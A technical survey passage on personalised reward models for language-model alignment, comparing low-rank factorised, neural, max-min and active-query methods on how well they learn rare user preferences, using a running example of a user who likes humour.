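The theorem has limited relevance to Ana for two reasons. First, it draws every user's pairs from the same source, so it covers people who have made too few comparisons but not people whose pairs lack something that other users' pairs contain. Second, C is the worst case, over all candidate reward functions, of the error on the responses a policy would choose relative to the error on the recorded pairs. If no recorded pair varied in humour and the policy tells jokes, some candidate has no error on the data and a large error on the jokes, so C is infinite. Sharing features doesn't prevent this, because with linear functions any one user could still have any preference vector.

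### Two practical versions

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a linear map from the final embedding of a trained reward model, a vector of 4,096 numbers, to the shared scores. It divides each user's loss by that user's number of comparisons, so someone with two comparisons has as much influence on the shared functions as someone with thousands. It also requires mixture weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so one function can't serve both Ana and Ben by changing sign, and the shared set needs separate functions for opposite preferences. The constraint also prevents any user's weight on humour from exceeding the largest humour weight in any shared function, which matters if only a few people love jokes.

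The table shows how often LoRe and a pooled linear model on the same embeddings predicted new users' choices correctly.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM is a dataset of prompts and responses scored by ten reward models. The 2,000 users in this test are simulated, and each user's reward is a weighted average of the ten scores, which is the structure LoRe assumes. In the most diverse setting, users typically follow one reward model almost entirely. The squares of a user's ten weights add up to 0.99 on average, where 1 would mean following a single model, so a method with ten clusters might do as well as LoRe. Even in the setting that the paper calls near uniform, the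 average is 0.55, equivalent to an even split between about two models.

The Reddit result comes from real annotators and is the most modest of the three. The PRISM result, a ten-point gain in accuracy from four comparisons per person, is hard to interpret. The 643 training users supplied about 2,470 comparisons, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in an embedding. A single linear reward could therefore probably reproduce every training choice, so the model could fit the data without treating users differently. A useful check would be to give each new user somebody else's four comparisons. If accuracy stayed near 71%, personalisation could not explain the gain.

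In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) encountered the same difficulty with a different method, PReF, which learns the shared functions with a neural network. PReF first arranges the choices in a table of users by response pairs and takes the table's singular value decomposition, which splits it into its strongest patterns. Maximum likelihood training starts from these patterns, and a ridge penalty on the mixture weights stops the scale from drifting. Without either step, results varied much more between training runs.

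PReF needs several users to judge the same pair. If everyone sees different pairs, a flexible network can learn to score each person's chosen response highly without modelling disagreement between users. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed without this overlap. PRISM lacks it, so they had language models label its pairs in the role of many users, giving 50 preferences per prompt. Fixed embeddings reduce the need for overlap because different pairs can still share features, but only if the comparisons far outnumber the features.

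The second dataset has 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length and formality. A language model compared responses written for new users with ordinary ones. PReF's responses won 77% of the time after five answers from the user, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Another method, VPL, which uses a neural network to encode a user's answers into a vector, won 78% of the time after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty. However, PReF chose which questions to ask each user, as CODuel did.

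In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF learned each person's mixture weights from 15 choices and then adapted GPT-4o's answers to that person. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The shared functions came from the simulated users, so functions learned from artificial tastes can carry over to real people. But these functions cover only the tastes in the simulation, so no mixture weights could represent a volunteer who mainly wanted something outside its seven attributes.

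Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six shared functions on PRISM with the simulated labels and 40 answers per new user. The singular values of the training table also levelled off after about the sixth, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest choosing k at that point.

### Shared adapters

A linear map can't recover a quality that the frozen embedding has lost. If the embedding hardly distinguishes dry wit from seriousness, training has to change earlier layers of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with few trainable parameters by keeping each original weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. "Low-rank" here describes the change to a layer, whereas in a factorised reward it describes how users'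 preferences vary.

Bose and colleagues describe a version of LoRe in which all users share the adapters and only the mixture weights differ between users. Their experiments use the linear version, so they provide no evidence about how much the adapters help. A developer could also give each user their own version of one of the two thin matrices, but that would mean 32,768 numbers per user for every adapted layer, too many to determine from ten comparisons. Shared adapters avoid that problem but need more data across all users, since they add far more unknowns than the 3,840 entries of A.

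### Mixtures predicted from a user's background

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace free mixture weights with weights calculated from known facts about the user, such as age and education. Their model, LoCo-RLHF, has the reward

r(c, x, a) = cᵀΘφ(x, a)

where c describes the user and Θ is a matrix of rank k. With 20 facts, 768 features and rank 5, the two factors of Θ have (20 + 768) × 5 = 3,940 entries, compared with 15,360 in an unrestricted matrix.

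The algorithm uses part of Θ's structure to reduce the penalty from pessimism. It first estimates Θ by maximum likelihood under the rank limit. A singular value decomposition of the estimate then gives k directions in the user facts and k in the features, and the algorithm projects the data onto them. Finally, it chooses a policy pessimistically in this smaller space. The confidence set is wider than it would be if the directions were known, to allow for errors in estimating them. Ana's standard error of 0.34 was too small because it left out these errors.

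With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

√(((d_c + d)k + log(1/δ))/n)

where d_c is the number of user facts and n is now the total number of comparisons. Without the rank limit, d_c·d replaces (d_c + d)k. In the example above, the limit roughly halves the bound. In simulations and on PersonalLLM, Lee, Sun and Liu found smaller gaps than with a greedy policy or with pessimism in the full space, especially when the rank was low and there were many features. Their method also held up better when they added irrelevant features.

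LoCo-RLHF can serve a new user who has made no comparisons, but it gives two people with the same recorded background the same reward, even if their choices differ. If Ana's love of jokes has nothing to do with her age or education, her two choices on humour have almost no effect on her reward. The approach is better suited to differences between groups, such as those in the paper's example, where college students supply the feedback for a system that preschool children will use.

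### User diversity and the fastest rates

Evidence that factorised rewards beat a pooled model is mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues found that unpersonalised baselines often did as well. Kang proposes that whether personal data should help depends on whether users' mixture weights span every direction of the shared features that can change which response is best.

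Suppose a rival set of shared features differs from the true set by g(x, a). If users' mixture weights stay the same, user i's reward for a response changes by wᵢ · g(x, a). The average squared change is

E[(wᵢ · g)²] = E[gᵀGg], with G = E[wᵢwᵢᵀ]

where the averages run over users, prompts and responses from the reference model. The diversity condition concerns rival features that keep the mixture weights nearly the same but lead to costly recommendations. For all of them, this average must stay above some fixed positive number. A simple way to guarantee this is for every eigenvalue of G to be positive, which means that no direction of the shared features leaves all users indifferent.

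Given diversity and the assumptions below, Kang proves that a greedy learner that keeps collecting comparisons has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. If diversity fails, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a fixed dataset whose responses come from the reference model, the expected gap is at most

D · e^(−cn)

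where n is the total number of comparisons and D and c depend on the problem. The number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε then grows as log(1/ε), which is what "fastest" means here. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 takes three times as many comparisons. Under the more usual 1/√n rate, it takes 10,000 times as many.

This speed depends on the margin assumption from Kang's earlier result on greedy learning, extended to every user. Under every candidate reward function, the best response must beat all others by at least a fixed amount Δ. Once the errors in the estimated rewards are below Δ/2, the learner picks the best response every time and the gap is exactly zero. The probability that the errors are still too large falls exponentially with more data. Without a margin, some prompts always have top responses whose rewards are too close for the data to distinguish,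 so the gap shrinks gradually. A linear model with freely varying weights still can't satisfy the assumption.

The margin also undermines the claim that diversity is necessary. An error in the features can change a user's best response only if it changes that user's rewards, and the margin means that change must be substantial. With finitely many users, the average squared change in rewards therefore can't approach zero. Kang's appendix in effect proves this. One theorem shows that diversity is equivalent to a minimum increase in prediction loss for all rival features that lead to worse responses, and a later lemma derives that increase from the margin and basic regularity conditions alone. Diversity therefore always holds under the paper's assumptions, and the lower bound for populations without it applies to no case. The fixed-data theorem doesn't list diversity among its assumptions.

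The condition is still sufficient, and the size of the average squared change still affects how quickly a learner can succeed. But the guarantee averages over the users who supplied the data, so it doesn't cover a new user who cares about a quality that none of them cared about.

Kang tested the fixed-data prediction with 10, 50 and 100 simulated users and up to 100,000 comparisons. The gap fell roughly exponentially in all three cases. However, each user's reward had only 25 unknown weights, and even with 100 users, each supplied up to about 1,000 comparisons, so separate models would probably have succeeded too. Kang also built a minimum margin into every problem. The simulations therefore support the exponential rate under favourable conditions, but they don't test a rare preference or a user with little data.

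### A preference held by ten users in a thousand

Suppose humour is one of five shared functions. Ten of 1,000 users, including Ana, have weight 1 on it and the other 990 have weight 0. The average squared weight is 10/1,000 = 0.01, which is positive, so the diversity condition can hold. But Park and colleagues' version of the condition compares the total squared weight, 10, with N/k = 1,000/5 = 200, and humour has only a twentieth of that equal share.

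Kang's formulas show the cost of such a small number. The exponent c is

c = γ²/(128(log K + 2B)²)

where K is the number of responses in each choice, B is the largest possible reward and γ is the smallest increase in average prediction loss that any costly rival causes. Take K = 2 and B = 1, and suppose that every pair differs by one unit of humour. A rival that ignores humour predicts 50% where the ten users actually choose the funnier response 73% of the time. This raises their average loss by 0.11 and everybody's average by 0.0011, so γ is at most 0.0011. The bound then needs at least 750 million comparisons to shrink by a factor of e. Because c depends on γ², making the preference 100 times rarer makes the guarantee 10,000 times slower.

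Such bounds are far too cautious for planning, but a direct count is also discouraging. If each of the 1,000 users makes 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, and 2% of pairs differ in humour, the dataset has 19,000 comparisons. The ten users who care about humour make 190 of them, and only about four of those differ in humour. Including humour correctly in the model would raise the log-likelihood by about 0.4 in total. An extra weight fitted to noise typically raises it by about 0.5, so the learner cannot reliably identify humour as one of the shared functions.

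The share of comparisons that are useful for learning a rare preference is the share of users who hold it multiplied by the share of pairs that differ in it, so a developer can raise either one. If every pair differed in humour, the same ten people would supply 190 useful comparisons and the log-likelihood would rise by about 21. Recruiting 500 users who care about humour, with still only 2% of pairs differing in it, would have a similar effect. Getting the same gain by adding users or pairs in the original proportions would take about 50 times as much data.

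Choosing k by where the singular values level off makes the problem worse. With 1,000 users, a taste with an average squared weight of 0.5 has a singular value of about 22, whereas humour's is about 3. As with PCA on anonymous data, keeping only the large values discards humour, even if the learner could estimate it.

### When sharing hides a gap

If no recorded pair varied in humour, the data contain no evidence about the humour column of A, so its entries depend only on the training procedure. A ridge penalty on A sets them to zero, and without one they may keep their random starting values.

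The zero is the more misleading outcome. A response that adds half a unit of humour has z = (0, 0, 0.5), so Az = 0, and both its estimated reward relative to the plain response and its penalty in the reduced space are zero. Ana's other comparisons may make AMAᵀ look well conditioned, so a learner that checks only the reduced space will treat her indifference to humour as certain. In the full feature space, the same response has an unlimited standard error because no user's data include differences in humour.

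Calculating uncertainty in both spaces avoids this mistake. The first calculation, the audit's check, uses all users' combined information in the original features to show where there is no evidence about the shared functions. The second uses AMAᵀ for Ana alone to show whether her own choices determine her mixture weights.

A reward feature can be learned well from pooled data even when one user's weight on it remains uncertain. Thousands of other people's comparisons may establish exactly which responses are funny, giving the model a separate shared function for humour. But Ana's weight on that function is still estimated from only two choices, and learning how much humour she wants requires more choices from her.

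## Training neural reward models when some users are rare

With fixed features, the learner only has to estimate weights. Many developers instead train the network itself on the text of prompts and responses, so that it can pick up qualities that a frozen embedding has lost. The network has millions of parameters and each person supplies only a few comparisons, so most of what it learns about preferences comes from other people. Developers therefore have to adapt the network to someone who has made few choices, and keep people with common preferences from dominating what it learns.

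### Encoding past choices

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. One network, the encoder, reads a user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution q over a short vector z, the user's latent code. A second network scores responses given that code. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[Σ log σ(r(x, a⁺, z) − r(x, a⁻, z))] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

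Here a⁺ is the chosen response, a⁻ is the rejected one, the expectation is over codes drawn from q, and p is a distribution shared by all users. The first term favours codes that help predict the user's choices. The second term penalises codes that differ from the shared distribution.

A new user needs no extra training, because the encoder produces a code in one pass. This suits a service with many users, provided each has made more than a few choices. If there are two equally common types of user and β = 1, a code that identifies the type with certainty incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. If people pick their favoured response 73% of the time, knowing the type raises the average log-likelihood by only 0.11 per comparison, so it takes seven comparisons for the gain to exceed the penalty. With fewer, training favours vaguer codes. In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder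 gives every user the same distribution and the reward no longer depends on the user.

Lee and colleagues attribute VPL's weakness when feedback is sparse to this collapse. In their tests, VPL predicted new users' choices less accurately than a single model for all users. The collapse isn't inevitable, since VPL worked well in Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation, where every user had two clear-cut traits.

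### Carrying uncertainty into the reward

Lee and colleagues' own method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), combines an encoder with shared reward functions. The encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian distribution over codes, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². It then combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones:

μ = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Each shared function also has a Gaussian in the same space. The closer this Gaussian is to the user's, the more weight the function has in the user's reward. There were 8 or 12 shared functions, depending on the dataset.

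For a pair of responses, let m be the weighted average of the reward differences that the shared functions assign, and s² their weighted variance. The loss is

−log σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

When the functions disagree, s² is large, the predicted probability moves towards 50%, and the pair has less influence on training.

Suppose Ana has weights of 0.88 and 0.12 on two functions that score a unit of humour as 1 and −1. For a response that is one unit funnier, m is 0.76 and s² is 0.42, and the correction lowers the predicted probability that she prefers it from 68% to 67%. Dividing m by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the correction never changes which response ranks first. VRF also doesn't penalise uncertainty when it chooses a response, so it isn't pessimistic.

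VRF's advantage is better-calibrated probabilities. Compared with the single model, it reduced calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM. On Reddit TL;DR, the error fell from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 comparisons per training user but rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122, with 150. VRF therefore makes most sense when data are scarce and the system uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide whether to ask the user a question.

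### Learning a starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do without an encoder. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), gives each user weights on two shared reward functions and learns a good starting value for those weights. Training rehearses the arrival of new users:

1. Split each training user's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. Start from the shared weights w₀ and take one gradient step on the support set: wᵢ = w₀ − α∇Lᵢ(w₀).
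3. Measure the adapted weights' loss Lᵢ on the query set.
4. Adjust w₀ and the shared functions to reduce Σ σ((Lᵢ − c)/s) · Lᵢ.

L is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, c is the median loss in the current batch of users, and s, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weighting changes. The factor in front of Lᵢ gives more weight to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly.

This extra weight is modest. The main experiments used two users per update. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, c is 0.7 and the factors are 0.60 and 0.40. For ten humour lovers among 1,000 users, their combined weight in training would rise from 1% to about 1.2%, even if each always had the higher loss in the pair. A high loss could also come from careless answers rather than an unusual taste.

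Most of MRM's benefit comes from its meta-learned starting point. On PRISM, removing meta-learning lowered accuracy for new users from 64.9% to 63.1%, while removing the extra weight for hard-to-predict users lowered it to 64.5%. Among the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, MRM correctly predicted only 37.9% of choices, compared with 37.2% without the extra weight.

Chance could explain that 37.9%, even if the model doesn't fail anyone completely. Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM has about nine test comparisons per user. With nine comparisons each, if a model were 65% accurate for every user, the tenth of users with the lowest scores would still average about 37% by luck alone. Finding the people a model really fails takes many more test comparisons per person.

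MRM suits a service that collects a few comparisons when someone signs up, because it makes one small update and stores two weights per user. But two weights can't describe much, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so only their signs and relative size can distinguish users. Cai and colleagues found no clear gain from using more than two functions, which may mean that capturing less common differences between people does little to improve results on these datasets.

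### Updating weights at test time

A simpler way to personalise a reward model is to put the user's past comparisons in its input and let it infer what the user likes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, checked whether models trained this way use the labels in those comparisons. They took cases the model had got right and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples, which made the opposite answer correct. The model's prediction stayed the same in 85.95% of these cases.

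The models made some use of the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new data was only 53%. The models had probably learned to recognise particular prompts and responses without learning what the choices implied. Explicitly instructing the models to use the labels didn't reliably help. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may use the labels better.

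Wang and colleagues' alternative, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), changes some of the network's weights for each user. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, and let v be a direction derived from the weights that produce the final reward. For each past comparison, P-TTT takes one step to reduce

v · Wk⁻ − v · Wk⁺

which changes the weight matrix W to

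W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is the step size. The formula needs no backpropagation when a user arrives, and the system can drop the examples from the input afterwards. This makes P-TTT a good fit for services where users' histories change often. Scoring took a little over half as long as with the examples in the input. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels again, P-TTT changed its prediction in 77.81% of cases.

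The P-TTT update adds up the differences between chosen and rejected responses without adjusting for how often each kind of difference occurs. If k consisted of Ana's three features, her 100 choices would add up to 12 on detail, 2 on formality and 2 on humour. The logistic fit gave humour the largest weight, 0.9, compared with 0.4 for detail and 0.1 for formality. P-TTT weights the features in the same proportions as a logistic fit with a very strong ridge penalty, which is cautious but gives a rarely compared preference little influence. Training could offset this by making activations differ more along rare dimensions, but only if the training data include enough users who care about them.

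### Adding unlabelled responses

Developers can generate responses far more cheaply than they can collect users' choices. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of responses that nobody has judged. It first trains a personalised model on labelled comparisons, then estimates the probability that each user would choose a response with a given score. It labels responses as liked or disliked where the estimate is confident enough, drops the rest, and retrains on the original comparisons and the new labels.

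Scores from an ordinary reward model aren't suitable for labelling individual responses with a single cut-off. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both rankings are right, but a cut-off of 50 would label the rejected response to the first prompt good and the chosen response to the second bad. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the scores in a pair. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty of ((r⁺ + r⁻)/2)², which pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero.

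Adding unlabelled responses lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. New users gained less, between 0 and 0.6 points in the same four tests, and each still had to supply labelled comparisons.

The unlabelled responses also help more when they resemble the labelled ones. In a simulated test with 20% of labels reversed, they added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled responses, but only 0.7 points when they all came from other models. The method is therefore likely to help less when a developer adds responses from an unfamiliar source to try to cover a missing preference.

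The table compares each method with a single model for everybody in the same paper's tests.

| Method | Dataset | Comparisons from each user at test time | Single model | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | PRISM | About 10 | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| VPL | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 9 | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| VRF | PRISM | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| VRF | PersonalLLM, most diverse | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
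| MRM | PRISM | About 3 dialogues | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| MRM | Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| P-TTT | UF-P-2 | 4 | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| P-TTT | PersonalLLM | 4 | 48.8% | 61.3% |
| PerSPL | Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The gains are largest for simulated users. UF-P-2 has only two types of user, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one, so four comparisons only have to distinguish between them. On Reddit TL;DR, PerSPL's model already reached 69.7% when trained without unlabelled responses, so its gain there is less of an exception than it looks. Rows from different papers aren't comparable. On PersonalLLM, for example, the single model scores about 90% in one paper and 49% in another.

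### Max-min training and small groups

Common preferences can still dominate a personalised reward model. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested VPL on simulated users from PersonalLLM. It predicted 86.7% of choices for users with common preferences and 50.3% for those with rare ones. The training loss adds up errors over all comparisons, so a small improvement for many users can reduce it more than a large improvement for a few.

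MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the goal of policy training. It fits a reward rᵤ to each group u and then chooses the policy that solves

max over π of min over u of { E[rᵤ(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

so training always favours the group that is worst off.

Max-min training can greatly reduce the majority's reward. Suppose response A gives the majority a reward of 0.9 and the minority 0.2, while response B gives both groups 0.5. Max-min training selects B, which lowers the majority's reward by 0.4 and raises the minority's by 0.3. If the majority is 80% of users, average reward falls from 0.76 to 0.50. This trade-off arises because one policy serves everybody. A system that is given each user's group can show A to the majority and B to the minority.

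The rule also compares reward levels between groups, although users' choices reveal only differences in reward within each group. Adding 1 to every minority reward would leave all the predicted choices unchanged but could make the majority the worst-off group. A linear reward avoids this ambiguity by giving a response with no features a reward of zero, but this convention doesn't come from users' preferences.

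Max-min training can't protect a group whose reward it estimates badly. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the original experiments, in which a language model writes film reviews. The majority wants positive reviews and the minority wants short ones. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. When the minority's share was smaller, the policy fell well short of one trained on the minority's true reward.

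The 20% figure applies to one small experiment and isn't a general threshold. The estimation error depends on how many comparisons the minority supplies, not on its share of the data. A group that supplies 1% of a million comparisons has 10,000, while one that supplies 20% of a thousand has 200.

### Sharing features between groups

Mukherjee and colleagues keep the max-min rule but model each group's reward as its own mixture of shared functions, as in the low-rank models of the previous section. They used film reviews and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure how well the resulting policies served the minority.

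| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is small. On mathematics, separate rewards do better once the minority reaches 15%, as expected when a group has enough data of its own and sharing mainly adds bias. Max-min training did worse on mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so differences between training runs are probably larger than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

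These results include only the minority's scores, so they don't show whether the majority's scores fell. They probably did in the mathematics task, because the majority mostly wanted brief answers and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions, which make answers longer.

The accompanying theory overstates how much sharing can help. One lemma bounds the error in every group's reward by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons from all users, regardless of how many come from that group. Park and colleagues' lower bound rules this out, because a group with few comparisons still has noisy mixture weights.

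### Specialists for minorities

Zhao and colleagues try to help minorities without lowering accuracy for anyone else. Their method, PAFO, first trains a personalised model on all users. It then makes a copy for each minority group and continues training that copy on the group's own comparisons. Finally, it trains one model to reproduce the specialists' predictions, with the loss

a · L_BT + (1 − a) · CE(σ(m_T), σ(m_S))

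L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded choices, CE is cross-entropy, and a sets the balance between the two. For each comparison, m_T is the reward difference under the specialist for that user's group, and m_S is the difference under the final model. The model trained on all users acts as the majority's specialist. PAFO requires group labels only during training.

The table shows prediction accuracy on PersonalLLM and on DSP, a benchmark with several preference styles. The overall accuracies imply that minorities made up 15% of each test.

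| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Extra weight for minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| P-RLHF, an earlier personalised method | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, giving minorities extra weight lowers the majority's score by 2.4 points relative to the single model, while PAFO lowers it by less than 0.1. On PersonalLLM, both methods raise the majority's score. P-RLHF had already achieved most of the improvement for minorities, and PAFO adds about five points. The main practical obstacle is that someone has to identify the groups before training, so a group nobody has noticed, such as five users who love humour, won't get a specialist.

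### Filtering the minority's comparisons

A developer can also choose which minority comparisons to train on. A simple filter keeps only the comparisons that a model trained on all users' data predicts incorrectly, because the network learns less from choices it already predicts correctly.

Keeping only the comparisons where a user disagrees with the global model can bias the data, as Ana's record shows. Suppose the global model gives higher scores to detailed and formal responses and lower scores to jokes. Its predictions differ from 24 of her 60 choices about detail, 18 of her 38 about formality, and both about humour. The filter keeps those 44 comparisons, and humour's share of the data rises from 2% to 4.5%. But all 24 remaining choices about detail favour the brief response, so a model fitted to them alone would predict that Ana dislikes detail, even though she chose the detailed response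 in the other 36. This bias arises because the filter keeps choices she made by chance along with her real disagreements. A developer can reduce it by also keeping some of the comparisons where she agrees with the global model.

Training a separate minority model on the comparisons that pass the filter does not change the majority's model. If the developer uses them to train a shared model instead, each one trains the model to disagree with the global model's prediction. This can reduce accuracy for the majority, so the developer has to check the majority's accuracy after training.

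### A dimension that nobody compared

If no recorded pair differs in humour, the data can't determine how much weight a neural reward model should give it, just as with a linear model. Adding b times a humour score to every reward doesn't change the reward difference within any recorded pair, so the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for any b. The comparisons that train VPL, VRF, MRM, P-TTT, the group rewards in max-min training and PAFO's specialists therefore can't determine b. Filtering doesn't help, because it only removes pairs.

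The networks will still give a joke some score, which depends on their pretraining and on how they generalise from other qualities, such as a casual tone. That score may suit the average person, but it isn't evidence about what any particular user wants.

PerSPL's loss on unlabelled responses does depend on b, because it applies to single responses rather than to differences, but this can make matters worse. Suppose the funny responses in the pool also tend to be detailed. The model gives them high scores for Ana because she likes detail, labels them as liked, and then learns from its own labels that she likes jokes. The same would happen for Goran, who likes detail but can't stand jokes. The unlabelled pool shows which qualities occur together in responses, but not which of them a person wants.

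The problem is easier if only Ana's own record lacks humour and other users have compared funny responses, because all the methods that share a network or reward functions can then use those users' choices. In P-TTT, the total change to W is ηv times the sum of the differences Ana has compared. If none of those differences overlaps with humour in the network's activations, her score for a joke stays at the shared model's value. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses other users' preferences more explicitly. Its reward model writes out scoring criteria for the user and averages the resulting scores with those it infers from similar users. This test-time step improved its performance by about 3%.

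This kind of borrowing makes better use of existing information, but relies on Ana resembling the people she borrows from. If the learner matches her with Goran, only her choice between a funny response and a serious one can reveal the mistake.

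## Collecting a few comparisons where the data are thin

Many services can ask a user a few extra questions, for example by showing two responses to a prompt and recording which one the user picks. If every question is about humour, the learner can learn as much about Ana's taste in humour from 30 new choices as from 1,500 comparisons of the old mix.

### How ADA-Off-C²PL chooses questions

Liu and colleagues designed ADA-Off-C²PL to continue after Off-C²PL has found a user's neighbours and pooled their comparisons. It has a budget of N questions, all for that user.

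1. Start with the pooled information matrix M and the preference vector fitted to the pooled data.
2. Search the available prompts and response pairs for the feature difference z with the largest √(zᵀM⁻¹z).
3. Show that pair to the user and record the choice.
4. Add zzᵀ to M and refit the preference vector to the pooled comparisons and all the new ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
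6. Average the N estimates, with extra weight on the last, and choose the response with the highest reward under the average.

The quantity in step 2 is proportional to the standard error of the reward difference between two responses, so the learner always queries the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. With only Ana's own 100 comparisons, this quantity is 0.71 for a pair that differs by one unit of humour, 0.16 for formality and 0.13 for detail.

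The average in step 6 is

θ̄ = (dλ · θ̂_N + Σ θ̂ₙ) / (dλ + N)

where d is the number of features, θ̂ₙ is the estimate after question n, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the final matrix. The better the final coverage, the more the last estimate counts.

Because M doesn't depend on the answers, a developer can work out all N questions beforehand and send them together.

Step 6 has no pessimistic penalty because the new answers are meant to add data in the thin directions that made caution necessary. A developer who can ask only a few questions should keep the penalty, since some directions may still be thin after the last question.

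### The bound and the imbalance measure

With high probability, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

√d · (1 + γ̂ √N_W) / √(λ_min(M_N) + N/d)

Here M_N is the final matrix. The numerator, which is the same as for Off-C²PL, has one term for noise and one for the bias from N_W mismatched comparisons.

The N/d term comes from how the learner selects pairs to compare. At each step, it selects the available pair it is most uncertain about. Each label reduces that uncertainty, so the squared uncertainties of the N selected pairs add up to at most about d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average uncertainty therefore falls as √(d/N). This argument covers only prompts and responses that the learner could have selected.

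How much λ_min(M_N) rises depends on how many directions are thin. Let λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_d be the eigenvalues of M before any questions. Liu and colleagues call M (d\*, N)-sample imbalanced if d\* is the smallest k for which

λₖ₊₁ − λ₁ ≥ ⌈N/k⌉

with λ_{d+1} counted as infinite. In words, d\* is the size of the smallest group of thin directions that could share N comparisons equally without the thinnest one overtaking the next direction outside the group.

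If response pairs can differ by a full unit in any direction, N questions raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least ⌊N/d\*⌋. Each question adds a whole unit when there is one very thin direction (d\* = 1), but adding one unit takes d questions when d directions are equally thin.

### Thirty questions for Ana

Ana's eigenvalues are 2, 38 and 60. For k = 1 the difference is 38 − 2 = 36, which is more than 30, so the condition holds with d\* = 1. The table compares three ways of using 30 questions.

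| New comparisons | Information on detail, formality, humour | Smallest eigenvalue | Standard error on humour | Error falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 38, 2 | 2 | 1.41 | – |
| 30 on humour | 60, 38, 32 | 32 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 10 on each feature | 70, 48, 12 | 12 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 30 in the old mix | 78, 49.4, 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.24 | 1.1 |

A standard error of 0.35 is small enough for the learner to tell whether Ana loves jokes or dislikes them. If her humour weight is 1, there is less than a 1% chance that most of the 30 new answers favour the serious response. But the estimated value of half a unit of humour still has a standard error of 0.18, so the learner can't reliably make finer distinctions, such as whether a joke worth 0.50 to her beats extra detail worth 0.40.

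After 36 questions, humour catches up with formality and the gain per question shrinks. With 60 questions, d\* becomes 2 and the theoretical lower bound on the rise is 30. The actual rise is 48, because the first 36 questions all go to humour and only the other 24 are split between the two.

New questions also help less when data from a similar user already supply the comparisons that were missing. Pooling Ana's data with those of Farah, who has the same tastes, gives eigenvalues of 80, 60 and 60. Thirty new questions then raise the smallest eigenvalue only from 60 to 75.

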